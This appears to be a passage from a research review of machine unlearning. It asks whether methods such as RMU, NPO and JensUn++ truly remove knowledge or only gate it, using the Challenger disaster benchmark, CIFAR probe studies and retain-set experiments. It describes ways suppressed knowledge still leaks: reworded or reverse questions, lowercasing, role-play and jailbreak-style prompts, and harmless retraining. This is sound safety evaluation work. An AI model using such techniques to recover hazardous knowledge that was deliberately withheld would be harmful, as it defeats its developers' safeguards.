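This method has the same two parts as the edited linear layer from the theory, a classifier and a displacement, but keeps them separate. *GUARD* (2025) instead combines detection and restriction while the model generates its answer. Ren and colleagues classify both plug-in modules and corrupted embeddings as suppression.

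### Image classifiers with a new final layer

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain from scratch, so researchers can compare an unlearned network with a retrained one, which is the real standard. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made networks forget one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The final layer of such a network has one weight vector per class, and the network picks the class whose vector best matches the features from the earlier layers.

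The researchers ran several unlearning methods but let them change only the final layer. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0.01% or less, and accuracy on the other nine classes was between 93.1% and 94.5%, compared with 94.0% before unlearning. These results were about as good as those from changing the whole network. The earlier layers didn't change in the final-layer runs, so the features still contained all the same information.

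Gao and colleagues derive how this happens under gradient ascent with a retain loss, for an idealized network in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their average $\mu_k$ and the class's weight vector points in the same direction. If the features stay fixed, unlearning turns the forgotten class's vector around to

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Images of the class now match their own vector worst of all, so the network never picks it.

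Methods that could change the whole network often left the features largely intact too. One of them trains the network on random labels for the forgotten class. The network's accuracy on that class was then 0%, but a probe trained on its features still identified the class 92.5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then prevented the shortcut by fixing each weight vector to the average of its class's features. With this constraint, the random-label method left accuracy on the forgotten class at 80.7%. This goes further than the ECO results because it suggests that the method had depended on the mismatch between features and final layer, not just that such a mismatch would have been enough.

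### The retrained control

A probe accuracy of 92.5% does not prove that the knowledge survived, because in the same experiment a probe reached 77.4% on a network retrained without any images of the class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, probe accuracy was higher on the retrained network (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%). The probe trains on labelled images of the forgotten class, so it can learn to recognise the class from general visual features that the network learned from other images.

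Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, found a much wider gap on CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy on the forgotten class was 98.2% for the original network, 45.1% for the retrained one, and between 46.0% and 83.4% for the unlearned networks. Both groups used the same network design, but their retrained controls differ by 32 points. Yong and colleagues started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, and the probes may also have differed. A probe score is therefore hard to interpret without a retrained control from the same experiment.

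Other tests don't always give the same result as the probe. The network unlearned with SCRUB had almost the same probe accuracy as the retrained one. But it scored 0.52 against retrained networks on a measure of how similarly two networks arrange the forgotten images, where 1 is a perfect match. Retrained networks averaged 0.80 against one another.

Yong and colleagues also retrained the networks on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, needed to reach 90% accuracy on that class. The SSD networks needed 25 to 35 epochs. Of ten networks that had never seen the class, seven reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. A method called Amnesiac didn't reach it in any of three runs, even though its probe accuracy was 74.7%. A network may therefore not be able to quickly reuse information that a probe can easily read.

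Yong and colleagues also prove, much as Reisizadeh and colleagues did for language models, that networks with identical outputs can have different features. In their example, they take a retrained network and, for forget images only, add a vector to its features that the final layer ignores.

### What doesn't carry over to language models

Editing the final layer works for image classifiers because each class has its own weight vector there. A language model's final layer has a vector for each token, and answers about dangerous viruses use mostly the same tokens as harmless answers. Reversing the vector for "2005" would stop the model from giving that year in any answer. To block one topic, a language model has to detect it earlier in the network.

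The retrained controls may also behave differently in language models. General visual features can help a probe recognise a kind of object that the network never saw, but general knowledge of English doesn't help it work out where an invented author was born. For arbitrary facts like this, a probe on a retrained language model should do little better than guessing, unless it can use the patterns in quiz questions that Feng and colleagues found. High probe accuracy would then be stronger evidence of leftover knowledge than it is for images. Gao and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work.

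### The case for an open gate

A separate classifier has advantages if an unlearning method is going to suppress knowledge anyway. Developers can test the classifier on its own and count its errors. Outsiders found the topic-line shortcut in ECO, and Liu and colleagues could fix it without changing the language model. A similar shortcut inside a fine-tuned model would be harder to find, and fixing it would probably require another round of unlearning.

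Developers can also choose which errors to accept. In one test, Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on 100 biology questions, 100 on cybersecurity and only two on chemistry. The table compares three ways of deciding when to block. With conformal prediction, the system also blocks prompts the classifier is unsure about.

| Decision rule | Misses (%) | False alarms, retain set (%) | False alarms, general benchmarks (%) |
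|---|---|---|---|
| Block if more likely than not | 26.8 | 8.4 | 18.5 |
| Calibrated threshold | 27.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Conformal prediction | 12.5 | 10.2 | 8.4 |

The operator of a service for students might choose the calibrated threshold, while an operator worried about chemical weapons might accept more false alarms to halve the misses. More training data can reduce both kinds of error. When Liu and colleagues added synthetic examples of unusual prompts, the TOFU classifier's miss rate on prompts with jailbreak-like text fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 1.65% to 0.08%.

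An explicit classifier can still make the mistakes described earlier. ECO classifies the whole prompt at once and corrupts every token if it flags the prompt, so a harmless question in the same prompt as a hazardous one would probably get a bad answer. Developers could reduce this problem by classifying each part of a prompt separately.

The more serious limitation is that the developer has to keep control of the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier and recover all the knowledge without retraining. This approach therefore suits models offered only through an online service, but it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

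## One event unlearned with coarse and with detailed data

If unlearning builds a gate, the training examples should determine what the gate responds to. Peleg and colleagues tested this with a real event, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. They made a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B, forget the same 25 facts about the disaster, once with each of two datasets. The coarse dataset follows the design of an earlier benchmark. The detailed one, SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), has more kinds of questions in both the forget set and the retain set.

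### Direct, reverse and indirect questions

Each fact is a single detail, for example that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question names the shuttle and asks for the detail. A reverse question gives the detail and asks which shuttle it belongs to. An indirect question asks for the detail without naming the shuttle, as in the earlier example about the disaster of January 1986. SUITE uses direct and reverse questions for training and keeps the indirect ones for testing.

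Comparing these forms helps to explain why a model misses some questions. A gate that responds to the word "Challenger" should catch the direct question and miss the other two, which don't contain the name. A method that only makes "73 seconds" an unlikely answer should work on the direct and indirect questions but fail on the reverse question, where the right answer is "Challenger".

A correct answer to a reverse question shows that the model can still identify the event, but it's weak evidence that it retained a particular fact. The reverse questions all have essentially the same answer, and only two space shuttles have ever broken up in flight, so a model could name the Challenger without knowing the detail in the question.

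Under the test's strict scoring, a fact counts as known if the model correctly answers even one of fifteen rewordings of its question. Ten of these are paraphrases and five are sentences with a blank to fill in. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of drawing out the answer, the fact would count as known $1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$ of the time. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that the model answers correctly every time. Each of the 25 facts is worth four percentage points.

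### Four kinds of harmless question

SUITE's retain questions cover the features that a badly placed gate might respond to. Some are about other topics, grouped into sixteen tiers by how closely they relate to the disaster. The closest tier covers facts about the shuttle other than its loss, such as the year of its first flight. The next is about the Columbia disaster, and later ones cover the Chernobyl accident, the Hindenburg and the International Space Station. The last five tiers appear only in the test, so it shows whether protection extends to topics missing from the training data.

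Other questions copy the sentence form of a forget question but change the subject. One asks how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Some share words with the forget topic, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, the lowest point of the ocean floor. The rest are general-knowledge questions, such as the year Julius Caesar was assassinated.

Peleg and colleagues report average accuracy on harmless questions. The original model answers only 51.1% of them correctly, so a score near 50% after unlearning means accuracy has barely changed.

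### Training on the coarse data

The coarse dataset imitates the one that Singh and colleagues used to develop JensUn. In the Challenger part of that dataset, 18 of the 20 forget questions contain the shuttle's name, and the retain questions are mostly about other space missions. To make the comparison fair, Peleg and colleagues built their coarse version from SUITE's questions. The forget set has only direct questions, and the retain set covers the Columbia disaster, the Apollo 1 fire, Chernobyl, Apollo 13 and Voyager 2's flyby of Uranus. The name "Challenger" appears only in the forget set, so the model can use it as a shortcut as easily as the code name in the Mercury example.

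The table shows how models trained on the coarse data did on SUITE's test. The middle column counts a fact as known if the model reveals it in answer to either a direct or an indirect question. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, and JensUn++ is the researchers' own method.

| Model | Direct (%) | Direct or indirect (%) | Reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 92 | 100 |
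| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The same models gave these accuracies on harmless questions.

| Model | General knowledge (%) | Same sentence form (%) | Shared words (%) | The shuttle, apart from its loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
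| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 |
| PDU | 87 | 20 | 64 | 12 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 |
| JensUn | 88 | 24 | 64 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 |

RMU's results fit a gate on the shuttle's name. The model revealed one of the 25 facts on direct questions, but 20 once indirect questions were added. It named the Challenger in answer to every reverse question. Its false alarms also followed the name. Accuracy fell from 44% to zero on the shuttle's earlier history and from 70% to 56% on questions with shared words, but by only two points on each of the other two groups. MMLU, the usual check on retained knowledge, shows almost none of these losses, with the model's score falling only from 58.0% to 57.2%.

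The results for NPO and PDU need a different explanation. The model unlearned with NPO revealed only 28% of the facts in response to direct and indirect questions together, but 92% in response to reverse ones. A block triggered by the event's name would fail about equally often on indirect and reverse questions, since neither kind includes the name. NPO's loss makes particular answers less likely, and no example in the coarse forget set has "Challenger" as its answer. So NPO probably suppressed or removed the details without affecting the model's ability to name the event.

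GradDiff had the largest drop on questions with shared words, from 70% to 42%, but this isn't good evidence for a gate because general damage explains most of the drop. GradDiff also lost 22 points on general knowledge and 30 on questions that only share a sentence form.

Testing only on the coarse data would have missed much of the harm. The retain test in that data rewords questions from the training set. NPO scored 76.5% on it, compared with 27.7% for the original model, because the retain loss had trained NPO on the answers. On new questions about the same five events, NPO scored 20.8% and the original model 36.0%.

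### "Challenger" and "challenger"

The questions with shared words use ten phrases from the forget topic, so their average dilutes the effect of any single word. Peleg and colleagues therefore looked separately at ten harmless questions that contain "Challenger", then asked each one again with a lowercase c.

The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten capitalised questions. It gave plausible answers to the lowercase versions, though many were wrong. When asked which American carmaker produces the muscle car named Challenger, it wrote a string of broken phrases about years and answers. When the same question used "challenger", it correctly answered "Dodge", so it hadn't lost the fact.

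The capitalised and lowercase forms are different tokens to a language model, and the forget set contained only the capitalised one. The researchers conclude that RMU learned to filter on that token, regardless of the word's meaning. However, lowercasing can change a model's answers even without unlearning. When asked which Royal Navy ship gave Challenger Deep its name, the original model answered "HMS Challenger" for the capitalised version and "Trieste" for the lowercase one.

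Other methods reacted to the word in different ways. JensUn repeated "No" instead of giving its trained reply, "No idea", for six of the ten capitalised questions and two of the lowercase ones. GradDiff's answers were poor in both versions, as would be expected from general damage to the model. Although NPO is meant to make the model forget the shuttle disaster, it brought the disaster up in two answers to unrelated questions. JensUn++ and PDU wrote fluent answers to all ten, though some were wrong.

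JensUn++ still gave false alarms on questions about the shuttle's earlier history, where it scored zero, though it kept its full 70% on questions with shared words. Asked when the shuttle first flew, it responded that it was unable to verify the information. It evidently distinguished the shuttle from the undersea trench, but nothing in the coarse data separated the shuttle's last flight from the rest of its history.

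### Training on the detailed data

SUITE's training set adds reverse questions to the forget set. Its retain set also covers the shuttle's earlier history, more distant events, general knowledge, and questions that share sentence forms or words with the forget set. The table shows results on the same test, with coarse training before each arrow and detailed training after it.

| Method | Direct or indirect (%) | Reverse (%) | All harmless questions (%) |
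|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 12 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 24 → 20 | 92 → 24 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

Peleg and colleagues conclude that both forgetting and retention improve significantly for every method except RMU. This slightly overstates the result, because NPO's accuracy on harmless questions fell by a point. The large drops on reverse questions are also weaker evidence that forgetting generalizes, because these models had trained on other wordings of the same reverse questions. Indirect questions are a fairer test, and the gains on them were smaller. NPO went from revealing seven facts to revealing three, and PDU from six to five.

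After RMU, the model still named the Challenger for 96% of the reverse questions, even though it had trained on them. At ten times the learning rate, it still revealed 76% of the facts through reverse questions, and its MMLU score fell to 23.5%, no better than guessing.

The main difficulty with this comparison is that the forget set and the retain set change together, so the drop in reverse answers could come from the new forget questions, the new retain questions or both. For some results, one of these causes is much more likely than the other. JensUn++ went from 0% to 36% on questions about the shuttle's earlier history, close to the original model's 44%. Training a model to forget more should not unblock those questions, so the new retain examples about the shuttle probably caused the increase.

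In one set of runs the researchers did keep the forget set fixed. They trained JensUn++ without the questions on sentence form, then without those on shared words, then without general knowledge. Forgetting stayed complete in every case, and accuracy on harmless questions fell by at most two points. Without the training questions on shared words, accuracy on test questions of that kind rose from 62% to 68%. This seems to contradict the prediction that such questions reduce false alarms, but the difference is about three questions, and the retain examples about the shuttle's history still contained the word "Challenger". It would have been more useful to remove those examples, or the reverse questions in the forget set.

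### Comparing runs with similar settings

The two sets of runs also used different training settings, because the researchers tuned each method separately on each dataset. The settings differed most for GradDiff. On the detailed data, its learning rate was ten times lower, and its retain loss had twice the weight of the forget loss instead of equal weight. A lower learning rate does less damage on any data, so we can't attribute the whole rise from 23.8% to 45.2% to the questions.

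The tuning tables allow a fairer comparison for three methods. PDU and RMU have runs with the same learning rate and loss weights on both datasets, and NPO has a pair that differs only slightly in learning rate.

| Method | Direct or indirect (%) | Reverse (%) | All harmless questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28 → 16 | 92 → 4 | 40.8 → 33.1 |
| PDU | 24 → 12 | 92 → 8 | 39.5 → 43.5 |
| RMU | 80 → 76 | 100 → 96 | 46.9 → 50.5 |

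Reverse answers fall just as much here for NPO and PDU, so the drop isn't a by-product of tuning. On harmless questions, PDU and RMU gained about four points, while NPO lost almost eight. In the published results, NPO recovered most of those points with its retain loss weighted three times as heavily. So detailed data makes forgetting cover more forms of question, but it doesn't protect harmless knowledge for every method.

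### Raising the retain weight

If a heavier retain loss makes the gate narrower, the model should more often fail to block questions worded unlike the typical forget example. Reverse questions are a reasonable test of this, because they make up only a sixth of SUITE's forget examples.

Peleg and colleagues varied the retain weight to find good settings, but their tables also allow a rough test of this idea. All these runs used the detailed data. Ministral is another model with 3 billion parameters, and Qwen has 9 billion. WGA is gradient ascent with each token weighted by the model's confidence in it.

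| Method and model | Retain weights | Direct or indirect (%) | Reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDU, Ministral | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 16, 16, 20, 16 | 12, 8, 24, 72 |
| SimNPO, Llama | 0.5, 1, 2 | 32, 32, 36 | 56, 68, 80 |
| JensUn, Qwen | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 48 | 0, 0, 84 |
| PDU, Llama | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 24, 20, 20 | 56, 48, 24 |
| NPO, Llama | 0.5, 1, 3, 5 | 16, 16, 12, 20 | 8, 4, 0, 0 |
| WGA, Llama | 0.5, 1, 2, 5 | 24, 36, 44, 36 | 44, 8, 32, 52 |

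PDU on Ministral fits the idea best. As the retain weight rose tenfold, the share of facts revealed by direct and indirect questions stayed near 16%, but the share revealed by reverse questions rose from 12% to 72%. Accuracy on harmless questions rose from 43.1% to 49.2%. The model kept blocking direct and indirect questions, the common kind of forget question, but mostly stopped blocking the rarer reverse questions. SimNPO on Llama shows a milder version of the same pattern.

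On Llama, though, PDU and NPO moved in the opposite direction. At the highest weight, JensUn on Qwen leaked far more on every kind of question, which looks like weaker forgetting overall rather than narrower blocking.

These are single runs on 25 facts, and the scores can be erratic. WGA's reverse score, for example, fell by 36 points between two neighbouring settings and then rose again. Most of the reverse questions share the answer "Challenger", which makes such swings more likely, because a small change in how readily the model produces that word can affect them all at once. SimNPO's 24-point rise could easily be noise. PDU's 60-point rise on Ministral is harder to dismiss, but the result on Llama was the opposite, so the tables don't establish a general effect of the retain weight.

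### Does a model store a fact once or twice?

Another possible explanation for the reverse answers needs no gate. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to answer when asked what B is, a failure known as the reversal curse. If a model stores the two directions separately, unlearning could truly remove the link from the Challenger to "73 seconds" and leave the link from "73 seconds" to the Challenger intact.

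Research on model editing, which tries to change a single fact in a trained model, is consistent with this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes in a review of that work that an edit can succeed in the forward direction and leave reverse retrieval unchanged. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained on facts in both directions could answer both ways, but their internal representations looked like two separate entries rather than one shared fact.

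*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that models know an association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. When models had to produce an answer, reverse questions were harder. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of the answers to direct questions and 74% of those to reverse ones. In multiple choice the gap disappeared, and nine of the thirteen models did better on the reverse questions. But multiple choice puts the name among the options, so a model could start from "Challenger" and check whether 73 seconds fits. The forward link alone would be enough to do this, so the result is compatible with separate entries for the two directions.

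The rival explanation fits the NPO and PDU models well after coarse training. These models had mostly stopped giving the details, even when asked indirectly, but could still name the shuttle. Their high reverse scores therefore don't show that the details are still in the weights.

Separate storage can't explain RMU's results. Indirect questions test the same details as direct ones, in the same direction. Yet the RMU model revealed 20 facts when the test included indirect questions and only one when it didn't. Those details were still in the model, and whether it gave them depended on the wording of the question. Separate storage also can't explain the false alarms on muscle cars.

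### How JensUn++ works

JensUn++ trains the model to refuse. To find a natural refusal, Peleg and colleagues asked each model questions nobody could answer, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular morning in 1863, and put "Unfortunately," in front of a typical reply. Llama's refusal is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

Training a model to refuse immediately after the question isn't enough, because the model may still continue with the right answer once it has started one. JensUn++ therefore sometimes lets the original answer begin and trains the model to break off. Half the time the refusal starts at once. Otherwise it starts after $i$ tokens of the answer, with a probability proportional to $1/i$. For an answer of three tokens, the chances of breaking off after the first, second and third are 27%, 14% and 9%. The forget loss is

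$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t}),\ \delta_t\big)\right]$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the partial answer followed by the refusal, JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and $\delta_t$ gives all the probability to the desired token at position $t$. Within the partial answer, the desired next token is always the first word of the refusal. The weights $w_t$ put half the total on the first position, because an early deviation changes everything the model writes afterwards. The retain loss uses the same weights and compares the new model's token probabilities with the original's.

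The method also rescales the forget loss during training. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, measured on the model's raw token scores, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_f\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\| + \epsilon}\,\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Suppose $\|g_f\|$ is 0.5 and $\|g_r\|$ is 0.02. The fraction is then about 0.04, which shrinks the forget gradient to 0.02, the same size as the retain gradient. With the settings for Llama, $\lambda_f = 0.33$ and $\lambda_r = 1$, the forget term ends up with a third of the retain term's influence. The rescaling applies only when both losses are above a small threshold, so the first step still comes entirely from the forget loss.

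JensUn++ also addresses the failures on prompts that combine a forget question with a harmless one. When it trains on a retain question, it may first show the model forget questions answered with refusals. The model then has to answer the harmless question normally even though the forget topic has just come up.

### Pairing forget and retain questions

JensUn++ pairs every retain question with a forget question of the same form. For example, it pairs the forget question about seconds after Challenger's liftoff with the retain question about Usain Bolt. It also pairs fill-in-the-blank forget questions with fill-in-the-blank retain questions.

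The linear model from the theory gives a possible reason why this could help. In that model, the forget question has the features $(1,1)$, for topic and sentence form, and its partner has $(0,1)$. An update that raises the score of the first and lowers the score of the second by equal amounts changes the weights in the direction $(1,1) - (0,1) = (1,0)$, so only the topic weight changes.

The researchers also used pairing for the other methods, then repeated the runs without it. Pairing reduced the share of facts revealed under every method that wasn't already at zero. GradDiff's share fell from 40% to 4% on direct and indirect questions, and PDU's fell from 60% to 24% on reverse questions. With pairing, GradDiff, NPO and PDU scored between one and three points lower on harmless questions, while JensUn and JensUn++ scored more than two points higher. In these runs, pairing mainly reduced misses,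 and it reduced false alarms only for some methods.

### Removal or a better-placed gate

After unlearning with JensUn++ on detailed data, the model revealed none of the 25 facts and scored 50.5% on harmless questions, against 51.1% for the original model. Peleg and colleagues then used JensUn++ to unlearn three more topics in turn: the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Afterwards, the Llama model revealed 3% of the 100 facts, compared with 14% when JensUn was used, and it never answered a forget question with gibberish. Translating the direct questions into French or Spanish, scrambling them or presenting them as role-play revealed no further facts.

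ECO showed that a gate in front of intact knowledge can also score this well. A uniform refusal doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone either. A gate would produce one, but so might a model that had lost the facts, since the researchers based the refusal's wording on how models reply when they don't know.

In one ablation, they trained the model only to refuse immediately after the question. The training loss fell below one millionth, yet the model still revealed 48% of the facts on the test. The forget loss can therefore nearly reach its minimum while much of the knowledge remains, as the theory implies. Training the model to break off partial answers as well reduced the figure to zero, but we don't know whether this removed the facts or blocked more ways of eliciting them.

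The researchers also retrained the models on the retain set after unlearning all four topics together. None of those examples contain the forgotten facts, so any facts the models recovered were probably still in the weights after unlearning, apart from some lucky guesses.

| Model | Facts revealed, JensUn (%) | Facts revealed, JensUn++ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 → 18 | 8 → 11 |
| Ministral | 20 → 45 | 0 → 23 |
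| Qwen | 4 → 20 | 10 → 12 |

JensUn++ appeared to unlearn the facts perfectly on Ministral, but harmless retraining brought back nearly a quarter of them. Almost all of these came out in answers to direct and indirect questions, which revealed 60% of the facts in the original model, none after unlearning, and 21% after retraining. The unlearning had therefore suppressed at least some of the facts rather than removing them.

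The small increases on Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret. If a gate doesn't fire on the retain examples, training on them would do little to change it, so a block could survive this test even if all the knowledge were intact. The wording of the refusal also affects the result. On the Challenger facts alone, a Llama model that had learned the refusal with "Unfortunately," revealed 16% after retraining, while one that had learned it without that word revealed 48%. The word seems more likely to have affected how firmly the refusal stays in place than how much the model forgot about the shuttle.

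A harder test would retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and then ask about the others. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) treats retraining on the forget set as the worst case and calls forgetting reversible if the original score nearly returns. Singh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on JensUn and recovered little of the held-out knowledge. This is better evidence of removal than any result for JensUn++, although a block that is hard to undo would look the same. Peleg and colleagues do not report running such a test on JensUn++ or trying to cancel its refusals inside the model to see whether the answers come back.

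## How the choice of retain examples moves the boundary

In the Challenger experiments, the forget set and the retain set mostly changed together, so it was often unclear which had moved the boundary between blocked and answered questions. Other researchers have kept the forget set fixed and changed only the retain examples. Most looked for false alarms, and few checked whether the model still gave the forgotten facts when a question was reworded.

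### Wikipedia text as the retain set

Li and colleagues wanted the boundary to fall within biology and within computer security. The model should keep basic facts, such as that ransomware is a type of malware, but lose expert-level virology and the groundwork for finding software vulnerabilities. They filled WMDP mainly with offensive knowledge because losing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, would make a model less useful to people with good intentions.

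The usual retain data for this task gives no information about where that boundary lies. RMU's retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects, which Ling and colleagues also used for their WMDP experiments. Most of these articles have little in common with a biosecurity paper beyond ordinary English. In the linear model from the theory, such a retain set protects ordinary English, but the gate can still respond to anything typical of virology, hazardous or not.

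The losses described earlier are consistent with this, since virology and computer security scores dropped far more than the MMLU average. Li and colleagues had prepared retain texts specific to biology and cybersecurity, which might have reduced these losses, but they used WikiText because they found that RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different in content from the forget text. They expected some loss of useful knowledge and suggested that developers release the unlearned model to the public and give approved users, such as virology researchers, the original.

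### Three kinds of neighbour

Neighbours are retain examples that are close to the forget set, and they can be close in different ways. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) illustrates the types with Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian born in Florence. If a model has to forget Varchi, Florence is a direct neighbour because a fact links the two. Leonardo Bruni is an indirect neighbour because he was also an Italian historian. "When was Donald Trump born?" is a syntactic neighbour of "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" because the two questions share only their sentence form.

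TOFU's retain set covers other invented authors, who are indirect neighbours. Datasets with direct neighbours differ in what they count as a link. Some require two Wikipedia pages to link to each other, which excludes Florence as a neighbour of Varchi because Florence's page doesn't link back to Varchi's.

A small calculation suggests why different types of retain examples should protect different questions. Each question has three binary features: whether it names Varchi, whether it concerns an Italian historian, and whether it asks when someone was born. The forget question is $(1,1,1)$, and distant text is $(0,0,0)$. "What did Leonardo Bruni write?" is $(0,1,0)$, and the question about Trump is $(0,0,1)$. A question about Varchi's birth that identifies him only as the author of a history of Florence is $(0,1,1)$. The table gives the least-squares scores, computed as in the Mercury example.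 The forget question scores 1 in every row.

| Retain set | $w$ | Trump's birth | Bruni's works | Varchi's birth, without his name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant text | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Distant text, Trump's birth | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distant text, Bruni's works | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding one neighbour to the retain set protects questions similar to it but makes the gate slightly worse on the other harmless question. Adding both removes the false alarms, but the gate then responds only to Varchi's name and misses the question that omits it.

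Chang and Lee introduced syntactic neighbours in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (2025), a study of models made to forget particular people or things. Bushipaka and colleagues report that Chang and Lee found unlearning did the most harm to questions with the same sentence form as the forget questions, and proposed a separate neighbour set to prevent it. The gate may partly respond to how a question is phrased, although general damage to the model's way of answering such questions could have the same effect. Removing only facts about a person would be unlikely to cause this harm, because Trump's date of birth has nothing to do with Varchi's.

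### Ten linked people for each target

A hard negative is a training example that lies outside a category but closely resembles the examples inside it. In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to retain sets. They chose 20 people with very popular Wikipedia pages, including Cristiano Ronaldo, as targets to forget. For each target, they picked ten other people whose pages link to and from the target's page, favouring those with the most-viewed pages. They used GPT-4o to turn the pages into 15,651 forget questions and 90,954 retain questions.

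Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without these neighbours in the retain set, which also included 50,000 general instructions with answers in both cases. On average across five unlearning methods, leaving out the neighbours made little difference to forgetting or general exam scores, but it made the score for retained knowledge much worse. They suggest that when the retain set contains only general data, the model has difficulty telling forget examples from retain examples.

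The 50,000 general examples didn't protect the people closest to the target. However, the retain test used other questions about the same neighbours that appeared in training, so it doesn't show that protection extends to linked people outside the retain set. The forgetting score came from the forget set, so it wouldn't reveal a gate that had become too narrow. The researchers also tried nine kinds of altered prompt, some of which avoid the target's name, but used them to compare methods, not retain sets.

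Their detailed results also show the effect of using no retain set. The table covers a Llama model trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about the target. Overlap is how much of the correct answer appears in the model's written answer. Probability is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for length.

| Model | Overlap, forget questions (%) | Probability, forget questions (%) | Overlap, retain questions (%) |
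|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 40.7 | 61.4 |
| Trained to refuse, no retain set | 1.0 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| Trained to refuse, with retain set | 4.7 | 34.5 | 58.3 |

The model refused nearly everything when trained without a retain set, but with one it refused the forget questions and answered the others, as a gate would. It hardly ever wrote the forgotten answers, yet it gave them almost as much probability as the original model did. Some of that probability may come from learning the style of the dataset's answers, since the same training raised the probability of correct answers on retain questions from 38.6% to 46.9%. But style can't explain why the model so rarely wrote answers to which it gave so much probability.

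### Public and private facts about one author

The boundary can also separate facts about a single person. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) want a model to forget where J.K. Rowling lives but remember her best-known book. Their formal goal is the gated model from the theory, which gives a new reply to the private questions and the original model's answer to everything else.

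The privacy experiment used 60 invented authors. The models had to forget the authors' parents, email addresses and home addresses, but keep their names, genres, birth details and awards. Each author's name appears on both sides of this boundary, so a gate would have to respond to the kind of fact in the question, not just the name.

When Tian and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retain set, the model lost much of the public information along with the private. They then added a retain term and compared two sources of retain data, public facts about the same authors and text from other domains. The public facts separated what the model forgot from what it kept more cleanly, but slightly lowered its performance on general tasks. A second experiment, on 30 books, showed similar trends. The choice of retain data was therefore mostly a choice between protecting knowledge near the boundary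 and protecting knowledge far from it.

### Direct and indirect neighbours compared

Bushipaka and colleagues compared neighbour types. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on facts about 20 lesser-known people, mostly writers and scholars, then used 98 questions to train it to forget them. One retain set had 364 questions on direct neighbours, and another had 1,144 on indirect ones. A third, balanced set had equal numbers of each for every person. All three also included 293 general questions. The last column of the table comes from a run that used the same procedure with all 1,801 retain questions.

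Each cell gives the forgetting score, then the score on a separate test of harmless questions. Higher is better for both. Before unlearning, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73.

| Method | Direct | Indirect | Balanced | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.96, 0.34 | 0.89, 0.65 | 0.97, 0.55 | 0.97, 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.57, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.79 | 0.70, 0.80 |
| NPO | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.60, 0.78 | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.63, 0.78 |

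The researchers conclude that a diverse retain set gives the best balance, but the results from their balanced set support this only weakly. With GradDiff and NPO, that set protected harmless knowledge less than indirect neighbours alone did. With DPO, it scored 0.02 higher on harmless questions but 0.14 worse on forgetting. Better evidence comes from comparing the indirect set with the full set, which adds only the direct neighbours. Adding them didn't lower any method's score on harmless questions, and it improved forgetting for GradDiff and NPO and left it nearly unchanged for DPO.

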